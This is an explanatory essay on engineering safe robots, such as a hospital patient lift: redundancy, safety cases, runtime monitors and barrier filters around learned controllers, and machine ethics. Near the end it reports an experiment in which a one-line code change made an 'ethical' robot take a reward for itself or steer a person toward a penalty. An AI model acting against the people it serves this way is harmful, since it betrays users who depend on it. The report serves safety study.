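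Identical copies of a program share every bug. One remedy is for several teams to write the program separately and to take the majority result. This assumes that separately written programs fail independently, which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested in a 1986 experiment. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, which described how to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson then ran each program on a million random inputs.

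The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed, about ten times as many as there would have been if the programs had failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed. Programmers working separately had made mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem.

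On average, a majority vote among three of the programs would still have failed about 19 times less often than a single program, but the improvement would have been several hundred times if the programs had failed independently. Professional teams might do better than students did in the 1980s, but an engineer who multiplies the failure rates of two programs is assuming independence, which this experiment contradicts. All 27 programs were also written from the same specification. If a specification treats every cough as a collision, separate teams can all follow it correctly and produce programs with the same mistake.

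IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety electronics. A draft of part of it (IEC, 2025) quantifies random hardware failures and sets out separate measures against systematic faults, as ISO 13849-1 does.

Designers must also decide what should happen when redundancy runs out. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on experience at the Large Hadron Collider, describes fail-safe logic that takes over once continued protection is no longer certain and may withdraw the permit for a hazardous operation. Withdrawing it while the patient is in the air would strand them there, but the same check is useful before the lift. If either lowering channel fails its self-test, the robot should not begin, and the patient stays safely in bed.

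### IEEE 7009 and its extension

ISO 13482 covers particular kinds of care robot, while IEEE 7009-2024 applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous systems in general. IEEE (2024) describes the latter as a technical baseline of methods and tools for developing, implementing and using fail-safe mechanisms. Regulators and users can use it as well as developers. Wallace, who chairs the volunteer group that wrote it, calls it a "requirement-based framework" in *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*. The 45-page standard is free to read.

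IEEE's original proposal, *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2017), set out plans for procedures to measure, test and certify a system's ability to fail safely "on a scale from weak to strong", with instructions for improving systems that performed badly. The scope that IEEE (2024) published with the finished standard, IEEE 7009, mentions neither a scale nor certification. A buyer who hears that a robot follows the standard should therefore ask what its maker tested rather than assume that the robot has earned a grade.

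The proposal justified the project on the grounds that systems that keep operating after a malfunction can cause harm, so developers need criteria for ending compromised operations safely. This reasoning suits a runaway machine better than a robot partway through lifting a patient. Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues saw a need to standardize the process of moving from fail-safe to fail-operational designs. A general standard can help a designer structure that decision, but the right choice still depends on the patient and the ward.

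The working group had expected to submit the standard for approval in October 2019, but balloting finished in March 2024 and the standard was published that July. The group is now writing an extension, P7009.1, which IEEE authorised on 12 November 2024. According to IEEE's *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2024), the extension will define capabilities for intervening when a system already in operation behaves anomalously. Farrell and colleagues still listed it as forthcoming in June 2026.

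### Software that learns from examples

Anomalous behaviour can have causes other than worn parts. *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (2021), written while the standard was being drafted, also lists the stresses of the operating environment and a system's inadequate model of that environment as causes of failure. Inadequate models are a particular concern with machine learning, because the software derives its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by engineers.

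One precaution is to keep learned software out of the safety function. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) distinguishes AI that performs a safety function from AI that controls equipment while conventional safety functions protect people. Another is to keep the safety system physically separate from the control system, as in a design for a nuclear inspection robot that Farrell and colleagues describe. A care robot may still need learned software to protect people. A conventional switch can detect that a chair is touching the bed, but recognising that a child has crawled under the chair probably takes a camera and learned software.

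For such components, researchers at the University of York published a method called AMLAS in 2021. Developers first define what the component does in the wider system and turn the system's safety needs into requirements for the component. They assemble suitable data, train the model, verify it on separate data, and check it again after installation. At each stage they add to a written argument that the component is safe. For example, a detector might have to locate the wheelchair to within 3 cm in every kind of lighting on the ward. Its data would need to include images taken at night and images of chairs half covered by blankets.

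A detector can meet all its own requirements and still be unsafe in a system that uses its output badly. The university's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) covers whole systems, and reached version 1.1 in July 2026.

Mathematical verification can also give guarantees about a trained neural network. For example, it might prove that no change in brightness within a stated range makes the network miss the chair in a given image. That proof does not cover an image with a different chair. Farrell and colleagues note that these methods struggle with large networks, and that even defining the property to prove can be difficult. A proof that a robot avoids people, for instance, requires a definition of a person that fits whatever the camera might record.

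An overall accuracy figure also counts all errors equally, though some are far more harmful than others. Farrell and colleagues point out that mistaking a give-way sign for a stop sign may matter far less than mistaking it for a 30 mph sign. A care robot that misses a chair delays the transfer, but one that detects a chair where there is none could lower the patient onto the floor. Developers should therefore set a separate limit for each error, with a much stricter one for false detections.

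### Testing, and the argument for safety

Engineers have to test the assembled robot as well as its components. Farrell and colleagues describe a robotic arm for capturing space debris, for which engineers wrote 20 requirements, including ones on collision avoidance and grip force. They used mathematical proof and software monitors that checked the arm as it ran, then deliberately introduced faults. The monitors could detect the faults, but tests on the physical arm revealed hardware limitations that affected requirements that had appeared satisfactory in simulation.

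Another of their cases involved a robot called BERT 2 handing a table leg to a person. Before the handover, the person's gaze, hand position and hand pressure all had to be right. Researchers used formal verification, simulation and physical experiments. They used the results of one method to correct the models and requirements for another. A team testing the patient lift could do the same. If a weighted dummy swings more than the simulated patient did, the engineers should correct the simulation before relying on its other results.

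A safety case brings the evidence together in a structured argument that the robot is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The main claim for the lift might be that it can transfer patients of 40 to 120 kg on a ward where a nurse can always arrive within two minutes. Supporting claims would cover the strength of the arms, the lowering system, the chair detector and the nurse's response time, each with its own evidence. This lets a reader spot weak support for the claim about the nurse even when the evidence about the arms is strong.

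Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that the problem of combining different kinds of evidence is still unsolved. A proof about the robot's decision rules, 10,000 simulated lifts and 50 lifts of a dummy are all useful evidence, but there is no agreed way to weigh them together.

A safety case can also become paperwork that doesn't test whether a system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found the aircraft's safety case full of errors. Many involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had been flying for 30 years. A hospital would benefit from having someone outside the project try to prove the safety case wrong.

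The argument can also go out of date. Farrell and colleagues recommend continuous assurance, which means using information from the working system to update the safety case. The lift could record how long nurses take to answer its calls. If they regularly took four minutes, the hospital would know that a central claim in the safety case was false, ideally before a patient was left suspended.

### Precaution and the reporting of errors

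The first step is to decide who must prove that a robot is safe. Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü apply the precautionary principle to intelligent machines because the machines' effects are uncertain and could be large. On this view, manufacturers must prove that a robot is not harmful, and they have a moral duty to anticipate the consequences of reasonably foreseeable developments.

Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü also want several layers of defence. The first is good design, and the next is a safety culture, in which managers and staff share a commitment to look for weaknesses and report errors. They argue that organisations should not punish people for errors unless their behaviour was egregious. Many people contribute to a complex system, so blaming one of them seldom fixes it, and people who expect punishment have a reason to keep quiet. If a nurse doesn't report that the lift nearly dropped somebody,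 the engineers lose the chance to fix it before the next patient uses it.

The case for precaution faces two difficulties. First, delay can do harm, since nurses injure their backs lifting patients by hand, and patients may stay in bed because nobody is free to move them. A fair assessment has to compare the robot with present practice. Second, Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü expect robots to improve through repeated trials, because some of a robot's properties emerge only in real situations. Under a strict precautionary rule, a maker would have to prove the robot harmless before running the trials that reveal its harms.

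Releasing the robot in stages would ease the conflict. It could lift dummies first, then healthy volunteers with two nurses standing by, and then patients on a single ward. The team would write down in advance which results would justify the next stage and which would make them withdraw the robot. This would still expose people to some unknown risk, but only a few at a time and with help close by.

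### Safety practices in private homes

Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü take their models from aviation, health care and nuclear power, though they acknowledge that the Fukushima disaster showed how dangerous a normally reliable industry can be. These industries have trained staff, controlled sites and regular inspections, but a robot sold to a private home may operate without any of them.

Error reporting in aviation depends on conditions that may not hold for robots in the home. In the United States, pilots can send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days. Pilots also know what a near miss looks like. Someone at home whose robot lurches and then recovers may not realize that anything important happened, or may have dementia and forget. Any complaint will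 probably go to the manufacturer, which has a commercial reason to keep it quiet.

The robot could do part of the reporting automatically. In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. Suppose 10,000 homes each have a lifting robot that makes four lifts a day. A fault that appears once in a million lifts would turn up somewhere in the fleet about every 25 days, so engineers could notice it far sooner than any single household would. But the records would come from people's bedrooms. An independent body would also have to receive them for the public to learn of faults that a manufacturer preferred to hide.

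Nuclear engineers also apply the single-failure criterion, which requires that no single failure prevent a safety system from doing its job. In its guide to the criterion, IEEE (2024) recommends single-failure analysis when a system is modified, as well as during design and acceptance review. A robot's manufacturer could do the same analysis before every software update, without the customer's help. But customers also modify the system when they buy a thick rug, move the bed or get a dog, and nobody repeats the analysis.

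Manufacturers can adopt practices they control, such as hazard analysis, checks on updates and automatic records, but they cannot supply the trained people who support an aircraft or a reactor. A home robot therefore needs a simpler task and a safer design. A company might reasonably sell a bed that turns into a wheelchair to someone who lives alone, but sell a lifting robot only to wards where a nurse can respond.

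## Can a simple, proven controller keep a complex one safe?

Engineers often cannot prove that a robot's main controller is safe, especially if it is a neural network. Runtime assurance lets them use such a controller anyway. A simpler program, which they can verify, checks the main controller's commands during operation and overrides any that would take the robot out of a safe region.

US Air Force F-16s have carried such a system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, since 2014. The pilot is the unproven controller. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) recounts that the aircraft dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. The system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above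 the ground. It responds to the aircraft's predicted path, so it works the same way whether the pilot is unconscious or disoriented.

### Checking that a way out remains

In its simplest form, runtime assurance repeats a short cycle many times a second:

1. The main controller proposes an action.
2. A monitor predicts the state that the action would lead to.
3. The monitor checks whether a backup controller could still bring the robot from there to a safe state.
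4. If so, the robot carries out the action. If not, the backup controller takes over.

The monitor has to look ahead because a failure can become unavoidable before it happens. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 mph. The car has not hit anything yet, but no brakes could stop it in time.

Suppose that a robot is driving towards a fixed obstacle at 1.5 m/s. Its brakes begin to act 0.2 s after the monitor orders a stop, and then slow it by 3 m/s². The distance it needs is the distance covered during the delay plus the distance covered while braking:

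D = vt + v²/(2b) = 1.5 × 0.2 + 1.5²/(2 × 3) = 0.300 + 0.375 = 0.675 m

The monitor must therefore order the stop while at least 0.675 m remains. (The separation distance for people is longer because they also move towards the robot.)

If the floor is wet and the braking falls to 1.5 m/s², the robot needs 0.300 + 0.750 = 1.05 m to stop. A monitor that still uses the dry-floor figure will trigger the stop 0.375 m too late, and the robot will hit the obstacle at about 1.1 m/s. The monitor and the backup controller both work exactly as verified, but the proof assumed a dry floor.

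The designer could assume that the floor is wet everywhere. The robot would then brake earlier than necessary on most days, and people tend to switch off a safeguard that keeps interrupting them. During the development of the F-16 system, one pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably be enough to make a pilot switch it off. The engineers therefore asked pilots to fly at the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. They used the results to set a rule that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained to start a pull-up that would clear the ground.

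### Simplex and ASTM F3269

The computer scientist Lui Sha set out the principle in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". His Simplex design switches between a high-performance controller and a highly reliable one. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation supervised by Sha, describes the design as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

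Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the idea with an example in which engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot prove a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list, prevent it from adding, changing or deleting items, and check whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is therefore always correct, however badly the fast program behaves. This approach is practical because checking that a list is in order is much easier than proving that a complicated program will always sort it.

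A robot's software usually cannot check whether a movement is the right one, but it may be able to check whether the robot could recover afterwards. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a secondary one. The secondary controller is based on the Boeing 747's, which had been in use for over 25 years. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle. The unproven part can also be a person, as with the hospital pump Sha mentions that lets patients give themselves morphine after surgery. The pump has to be safe however often they press the button.

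The standards body ASTM turned this approach into a standard for unmanned aircraft, F3269, first approved in 2017. The current edition is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It allows an aircraft to use a "complex function", such as a machine-learning autopilot, that has not met the usual aviation standards. Four other parts do have to meet the level of rigour that a safety assessment demands:

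- an input manager, which checks incoming data
- a safety monitor
- one or more recovery functions, which are the backup controllers
- a switch that connects either the complex function or a recovery function to the aircraft

The standard sets two boundaries. Crossing the inner one triggers a recovery function, and crossing the outer one means the system has failed. The space between them has to be wide enough for the whole recovery, including detecting the problem and switching controllers. In the braking example, the outer boundary is the obstacle itself and the inner one is at least 0.675 m in front of it.

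Designers also have to work out where the system protects people, because it works only where the monitor can detect trouble and a recovery function can deal with it. A patient lift might be able to detect a slipping patient at any point but have no safe way to recover in the gap between the bed and the chair. ASTM requires designers to use the system only within its coverage, so they would have to close the gap, for instance by pushing the chair against the bed.

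### Control barrier functions

A Simplex system switches abruptly from one controller to another. Many newer systems adjust the proposed action by the smallest amount that keeps it safe, and engineers call these safety filters. They commonly use a control barrier function, a quantity *h* calculated from the robot's state. The designer chooses *h* so that it is zero or more in the safe region and negative outside it. The filter then permits only actions that satisfy

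dh/dt ≥ −γh

where dh/dt is the rate at which *h* changes and γ is a positive number chosen by the designer. In words, *h* may not fall faster than γ times its current value. As *h* shrinks, so does the rate at which it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all. It follows that *h* at time *t* is at least h(0)e^(−γt), which never becomes negative if the robot starts in the safe region.

For an arm working near a vase, *h* could be the distance between the robot's hand and the vase, minus a 5 cm margin. If the hand moves straight towards the vase at speed *v*, *h* falls at *v*, so the condition becomes v ≤ γh. With γ set to 2 per second, the hand may approach at up to 1 m/s when *h* is 0.5 m, but only up to 0.2 m/s when *h* is 0.1 m. With a larger γ, the hand could get closer before it had to slow down, but it would then have to slow more sharply.

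Among the actions that satisfy the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the proposed action *u*₀, by minimising ‖u − u₀‖². If the main controller tries to move the hand diagonally past the vase, the filter reduces the motion towards the vase and leaves the sideways motion unchanged. The arm can then slide past the vase instead of stopping in front of it.

This version assumes that the arm can change speed almost instantly. For a heavier robot, *h* becomes the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance D. At 1.5 m/s on a dry floor, *h* is 1.325 m when the robot is 2 m away, and zero when it is 0.675 m away. On the wet floor, the true value of *h* at 0.675 m is −0.375 m, but software that still uses the dry-floor D will calculate zero.

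The hard part is finding a suitable *h*. At every point in the safe region, there must be at least one action the robot can take that satisfies the condition. If *h* ignored stopping distance, the filter could let a heavy robot reach a point where its brakes couldn't stop it in time.

### Filters on robots that follow instructions in words

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes camera images and a plain-language instruction, such as "put the bowl on top of the cabinet", and produces movements for a robot arm. These models learn mainly from recordings of people controlling robots. They can handle many tasks, but they often knock into objects that were not present in training.

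Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, were the first to put a barrier filter on such a model. A second AI model identifies the object most likely to be in the way, a detector finds it in the camera image, and software uses depth measurements to enclose it in an ellipsoid. The filter then keeps this ellipsoid apart from another around the robot's hand. The researchers tested the filter on SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark they built with 1,600 trials in 32 scenes, where household objects stood near the item the robot had to pick up or directly in the arm's path.

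Two later projects extended the protection. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, guard the whole arm and whatever it is holding, using a map of all the occupied space around the robot. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, guards the gripper, wrist and forearm, and tracks an obstacle as it moves. All three used versions of the same model, π0.5, in simulation:

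| Filter | Obstacles | Trials with a collision | Trials with the task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Fixed | 82.9% without filter, 31.1% with it | 57.8% without filter, 67.5% with it |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | Fixed | 76.9% without filter, 8.8% with it | 49.1% without filter, 55.5% with it |
| Agarwal | Mostly moving | 65.6% without filter, 27.3% with it | 62.9% without filter, 61.4% with it |

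The projects used different test conditions and counted collisions differently, so comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows. In every project, the filter prevented more than half of the collisions without retraining the model. In the first two projects, it also helped the robot finish more tasks, partly because the arm no longer knocked over objects that then got in its way.

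Even in the best result, the robot collided in about one trial in eleven, so this is not a guarantee of safety. A robot in ordinary use would probably collide less often, because the benchmark's obstacles are deliberately put in awkward places.

Some evidence also comes from real robots. Wilkinson and colleagues trained an arm to put a banana in a bowl, using 430 demonstrations with no obstacles. In one continuous trial with the filter, the arm did this twice while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way, and *h* stayed positive throughout. But the software calculated *h* from the robot's own sensors, so *h* would also have stayed positive if the sensors had missed something. Agarwal ran 16 trials with a filter and 16 without on a small arm, while somebody moved the obstacle by hand. The arm touched the obstacle in 3 trials with the filter and 11 without it. It completed its task in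 11 trials with the filter and 13 without it.

### Safe but stuck

A filter can prevent collisions and still leave a robot unable to finish its task. Wilkinson and colleagues also tested Hu and colleagues' older filter under the same conditions as their own. The robot avoided collisions in 91.2 per cent of trials with the newer filter and 73.0 per cent with the older one, but it completed fewer tasks with the newer filter, 55.5 per cent against 68.1. With either filter, just over half of trials were both successful and free of collisions. In some failures, the main controller kept reaching for an object that the filter blocked it from touching.

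Corrections can also push a learned controller into situations that were missing from its training. Hu and colleagues' filter lifted the arm higher than in almost any of the training examples, after which the model could behave erratically. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) address this by using the same number of demonstrations but varying them, so that the arm reaches its goal by curved paths and from the left or right as well as directly. In tests on a real arm with obstacles in its way, the share of trials completed safely rose from zero with ordinary training to as much as 90 per cent with the varied demonstrations.

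Another approach, described in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025), is to stop the robot along the path it was already following. This keeps the robot in familiar positions, but Huang and colleagues point out that it cannot take the robot around an obstacle on that path.

In Agarwal's tests with fixed obstacles, the arm avoided the obstacle but failed its task in 1.5 per cent of trials without a filter and 21.9 per cent with one. Overall task success hardly changed, so the filter mostly turned failures with a collision into failures without one. For an arm holding a banana, getting stuck is much better than hitting someone, but that exchange would be much less welcome if the robot were holding a patient.

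### What the guarantee assumes

Hu and colleagues prove that the robot's hand will not hit the obstacle if the system has identified the obstacle correctly and the ellipsoids completely enclose both the obstacle and the hand. They trace the remaining collisions mainly to failures of these conditions, when the software picked the wrong object, misjudged its position or underestimated its size. Other parts of the arm, which the filter did not guard, also occasionally hit things.

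A monitor usually relies on the same sensors as the controller it supervises, so one error can affect both. The input manager in ASTM's standard would catch a compass heading of 400 degrees, because no such heading exists. It could easily miss the error if a camera system failed to detect a glass bottle and reported an empty table, since tables are often empty. An independent sensor of another kind, such as a touch-sensitive cover on the robot's arm, would give some protection.

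Better sensing would not remove every collision. In one of Agarwal's test conditions, the obstacle moved 30 cm and the arm hit it in 22.4 per cent of trials. When the filter had the obstacle's exact shape and movement from the simulator, the arm still hit it in 18.4 per cent. The filter only approximates how the arm's joints will respond to a command, and it does not protect the elbow or upper arm.

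The filter's model of the robot and its surroundings can be wrong in other ways, as it was on the wet floor. Wilkinson and colleagues' proof assumes that the arm's motors closely follow the commanded speeds and that a held object stays fixed in the gripper. If the object slips far enough, it can hit something outside the volume the filter protects. Engineers can allow for a range of errors by planning for the worst case within it, but they have to assume that range, and a wider range makes the robot more hesitant.

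The fallback also has to be safe, and sometimes no safe fallback exists. If no action satisfies all the conditions in Agarwal's filter, the filter lets the original command through, which leaves the robot unprotected. Hobbs and colleagues recommend a backup controller for such cases. The F-16 has a good one, because pulling up is nearly always safe when the ground is close. Even so, the engineers blocked the manoeuvre during landing and aerial refuelling, when a sudden climb could cause an accident. A patient lift would need a lowering routine that works from every height and angle at which the monitor might trigger it, but that routine would probably depend on the same motors as the main controller.

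### Writing "do not drop the patient" as a formula

"Keep your distance" is easy to turn into *h* because distance is a single quantity that sensors can measure. Preventing a fall is harder because a fall can happen in many ways, and each needs its own measurement.

A patient lying across a robot's two padded arms will slide off if the arms tilt too far. In a simple model, sliding begins when the tangent of the tilt angle exceeds the coefficient of friction. With a coefficient of 0.4, that happens at about 22 degrees, so the designer could define *h* as 22 degrees minus the current tilt. But a silky nightgown might halve the friction, and the patient would then start to slide at about 11 degrees, while *h* was still well above zero. A patient who twists to grab the bed rail could also fall when the arms are level.

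Some parts of the duty are easier to express. If a patient can safely hang for 120 seconds and the backup controller takes 15 seconds to lower them, the monitor should switch to the backup no later than 105 seconds after the lift stalls. Limits on the robot's speed and the pressure of its arms are also simple to write, but a designer has to check that the robot can meet all of them at once, since holding a slipping patient may take more pressure than the limit allows.

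Researchers are trying to learn *h* from data for cases where nobody can write it down. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) includes tests on a robot handling a bag. Without a filter, the robot always lifted the bag and spilled it. The learned filter relies on a neural network that predicts how the scene will change, and it needed data from the robot's normal controller to work well. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes filters, tested only in simulation, that take their constraints from language, such as which of three objects to avoid. Such methods might eventually cover something like a patient's grip on a rail. But a learned *h* is another neural network that engineers would have to verify, which is the problem runtime assurance was meant to avoid.

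### How much less there is to verify

Despite these limits, runtime assurance can save a great deal of work. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a more complex main controller does not make the safeguard harder to verify, and that engineers need not verify the safeguard again when they change that controller. A manufacturer could therefore retrain a robot's neural network every month and keep the same verified backup. According to Sha, engineers still have to prove that the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part always runs on time, and that it works correctly despite any fault they have planned for. These requirements are demanding, but engineers already know how to meet them for small programs.

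This approach saves the most work when the monitor needs only simple measurements, such as joint angles, wheel speeds or the load on a motor. It saves much less when the monitor depends on a camera and a learned detector, because most of the difficulty moves from the controller to the detector. The calculation in Hu and colleagues' filter involves a single condition and takes about a third of a millisecond, but its guarantee depends on two neural networks finding the right obstacle.

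For the patient lift, engineers could reasonably put verified limits on speed, tilt and hanging time around a learned controller. They would still need evidence from trials that the learned controller rarely lets a patient slip for reasons those limits do not cover. ASTM similarly warns designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed main controller.

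## Can moral rules built into a robot prevent harm?

Verified limits on speed, tilt and hanging time can help keep a robot from dropping a patient, but a robot can stay within every limit and still lift a patient who refuses to be lifted. Since about 2005, researchers in a field called machine ethics have tried to handle such cases by putting moral rules into the robot's software.

### Moor's four types of machine

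In 2006 the philosopher James Moor sorted machines into four types. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose use helps or harms people. An implicit ethical agent is one whose designers built it to avoid harm, such as a cash machine that pays out the right amount. An explicit ethical agent represents moral considerations in its software and reasons with them. A full ethical agent can also justify its moral judgements, as an adult human can.

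A robot with a gate switch or a barrier filter is an implicit agent. In his contribution to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), Alejandro Rosas explains that the programmers of such a machine use moral principles but the machine does not. It contains only rules that connect facts to actions, like "if the gate opens, cut the power". An explicit version of the patient lift would store "protect the patient from injury" and "respect the patient's wishes" as separate considerations and compare them whenever they conflicted. That would not settle whether anyone could fairly blame the lift for the result.

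### What "do no harm" leaves to the designer

In *Designing robots that do no harm*, Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023) start with the least controversial rule they can find for a healthcare robot and show how much it leaves undecided.

The designer has to say which effects count as harm. Hutler and colleagues don't count a robot vacuum cleaner bumping someone's toe as harm, but a supermarket cleaning robot that knocks away an old person's cane may cause a serious injury. A surgical robot has to cut the patient, so its rules must allow the planned incision but still count a nicked artery as harm. Hutler and colleagues also include emotional harm and loss of dignity. If a patient's gown rides up in front of visitors during a lift, the robot's force sensors won't detect the harm.

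The rule also protects each person separately, so a robot may not injure one person to spare several others. This principle is familiar in medical ethics, but it doesn't settle what the robot should do if a nurse's hand is trapped under one of its arms and the quickest way to free the hand would tip the patient.

Moral rules can also cover harm that the robot did not cause. Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, from his 1942 story "Runaround", forbids a robot to hurt people or to let them come to harm through inaction. Taken literally, the second half would require a patient lift to respond to every accident it could detect. Hutler and colleagues propose a limited "sphere of responsibility" based on the robot's task and abilities. A care robot that cannot climb stairs has no duty to prevent a fall on the floor above, though it may have a duty to phone for help if it detects one.

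Some failures to act count as causing harm. If a surgical robot leaves a sponge inside a patient, it causes the infection that follows, because removing the sponge was part of the job it had begun. By the same reasoning, a robot that lifts a patient off the bed and then does nothing causes any harm that results, rather than merely allowing it.

People also choose risks for themselves. The philosopher Tom Sorell, in Robohub's *Asimov's laws of robotics are not the moral guidelines they appear to* (2017), considers an older person who wants to go for a steep walk and might fall, but who can reasonably prefer the after-effects of a fall to constant monitoring. Sorell argues that a care robot should respect a competent adult's decision so long as only minor injury results, and should neither stop the person nor tell anyone else. But somebody has to define "competent" and "minor" in advance, even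 though the same fall can bruise one 80-year-old and break another's hip.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed an early system of moral rules for armed robots. He took the rules from the laws of war, where lawyers had already defined many of the terms. His "ethical governor" is a program that sits between the weapon and the software that proposes to fire it. It blocks any shot that would break a prohibition, and allows the rest only if the robot's orders call for them.

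Arkin tested the governor in simulated combat. New Scientist reported that drones programmed with it could hold their fire, or try to limit casualties, when fighting near a school or hospital. In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), Charisi, Dennis and colleagues class the governor with designs that use rules to constrain a robot's choices. They consider such methods best suited to limited fields where designers can predict the decisions a robot will face.

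The governor can also default to not firing, which in most cases harms nobody. A patient lift holding someone in mid-air has no such default, so a governor could block every option, just as Scheutz's list of forbidden actions could.

Charisi and colleagues describe a design by Louise Dennis and others that avoids this deadlock. The robot's software has a strict ranking of principles, such as "do no harm" above "do not damage property". If every available action breaks some principle, the software picks the least bad one according to the ranking, so the lift would always have an action to take. But the ranking works only if another program has correctly labelled each action with the principles it breaks. Leaving a patient suspended for one minute might break only "avoid discomfort", while two hours breaks "do no harm", so the label depends on predicting when help will come.

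### Simulating the outcome of each action

Alan Winfield's group in Bristol built that kind of prediction into the robot. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a "consequence engine", which simulates each action the robot could take next and scores the danger to everyone nearby. The paper gives the example of a robot and a person both heading for a hole in the ground, with outcomes scored from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

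| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe and the person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person before the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe and the person falls in |

The robot then applies a short rule. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, it chooses among the actions that are safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action that leaves the person in least danger, which in this case is to cause a collision. Standing still, the usual fail-safe response, is as bad for the person as driving into the hole.

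Winfield and colleagues tested the design on small wheeled robots, using a second robot as the person and a 60 cm square marked in software as the hole. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate 300 seconds in half a second. That was enough to compare about 30 actions, looking 10 seconds ahead for each, before starting again with updated positions.

When the rescuer was alone, it avoided the hole every time. When the second robot headed for the hole, the rescuer left its route and drove into that robot's path, which triggered the second robot's obstacle avoidance and turned it away. The rescue succeeded in every run. But the experimenters had made perception easy by using an overhead camera system to supply the robots' positions and by including the hole's location in the rescuer's software.

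### Two robots in danger at once

In the third trial, two robots headed for the hole from equal distances. Winfield's (2014) blog post *Towards an Ethical Robot*, which has the same title as the paper, gives the results of 33 runs. The rescuer saved one robot in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14. It had time to save one, but in the failed runs it started towards one robot, turned towards the other and reached neither. Winfield calls this dithering. The rescuer succeeded when small differences in starting position and timing made one robot appear to be in danger first.

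The engine recalculated every half second and kept no record of its previous choice. This had helped in the second trial, because each new calculation corrected the errors of the last. But when two robots were in equal danger, it meant the rescuer could change its choice of which one to save with each calculation.

Winfield and colleagues decided not to add a rule for breaking ties, arguing that it would raise an ethical question engineers should not settle alone. That is right if the choice is between an adult and a child, but less convincing if it is between two identical robots, because sticking with the first choice would have saved one of them and wronged nobody.

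A robotic patient lift could face a similar choice if a second patient began to climb out of bed while the first was in the air. A robot that scored the danger to everyone on the ward might start to lower the first patient, turn towards the second, then turn back. A narrower sphere of responsibility would settle the choice in advance. The robot would be responsible for the patient it was already lifting, so it would finish that lift and call a nurse for the other.

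Outcomes are also only part of what matters to a patient. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?*, Winfield explains that engineers can build a robot that judges actions by their consequences because software can estimate them, but it is much harder to see how to build one around duties or virtues. Even if a simulator can predict whether a patient will fall, that prediction can't determine how much weight to give the patient's refusal.

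### Changing one line of code

The ability to predict what will help someone can also be used to hurt them. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, demonstrated this with two humanoid robots. One played a person choosing between two buttons, one that brought a reward and one that brought a penalty. The other was an assistant programmed with the right answer. It predicted which button the "person" was heading for and compared five actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, and pointing to either button.

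In the original version, the assistant pointed to the correct button whenever the other robot, which stood in for a person, headed for the wrong one. Otherwise it stayed out of the way. The researchers then changed the single line of code that scored how desirable each outcome was. One change made the assistant take the rewarded button for itself, sometimes blocking the other robot. Another change, which only reversed the sign of the other robot's score, made the assistant direct that robot to the penalty.

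Vanderelst and Winfield admit that this is hardly surprising, but it leads them to doubt that anyone should build ethical decision-making into robots on which people's safety depends. A dishonest manufacturer could alter the score to exploit customers, a technician could choose the wrong setting, and a hacker could turn a whole fleet against its users.

An attacker could make a lifting robot hurt a patient whether or not it has moral rules, but Vanderelst and Winfield argue that explicit rules make the attack much easier because they concentrate the robot's behaviour in a few lines of code. This is a good reason to keep the lift's verified limits on speed and tilt in separate software that the moral rules cannot change. Those limits would not stop a corrupted robot from deliberately leaving someone in the air, but the hanging-time monitor would, unless the attacker had also tampered with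 it.

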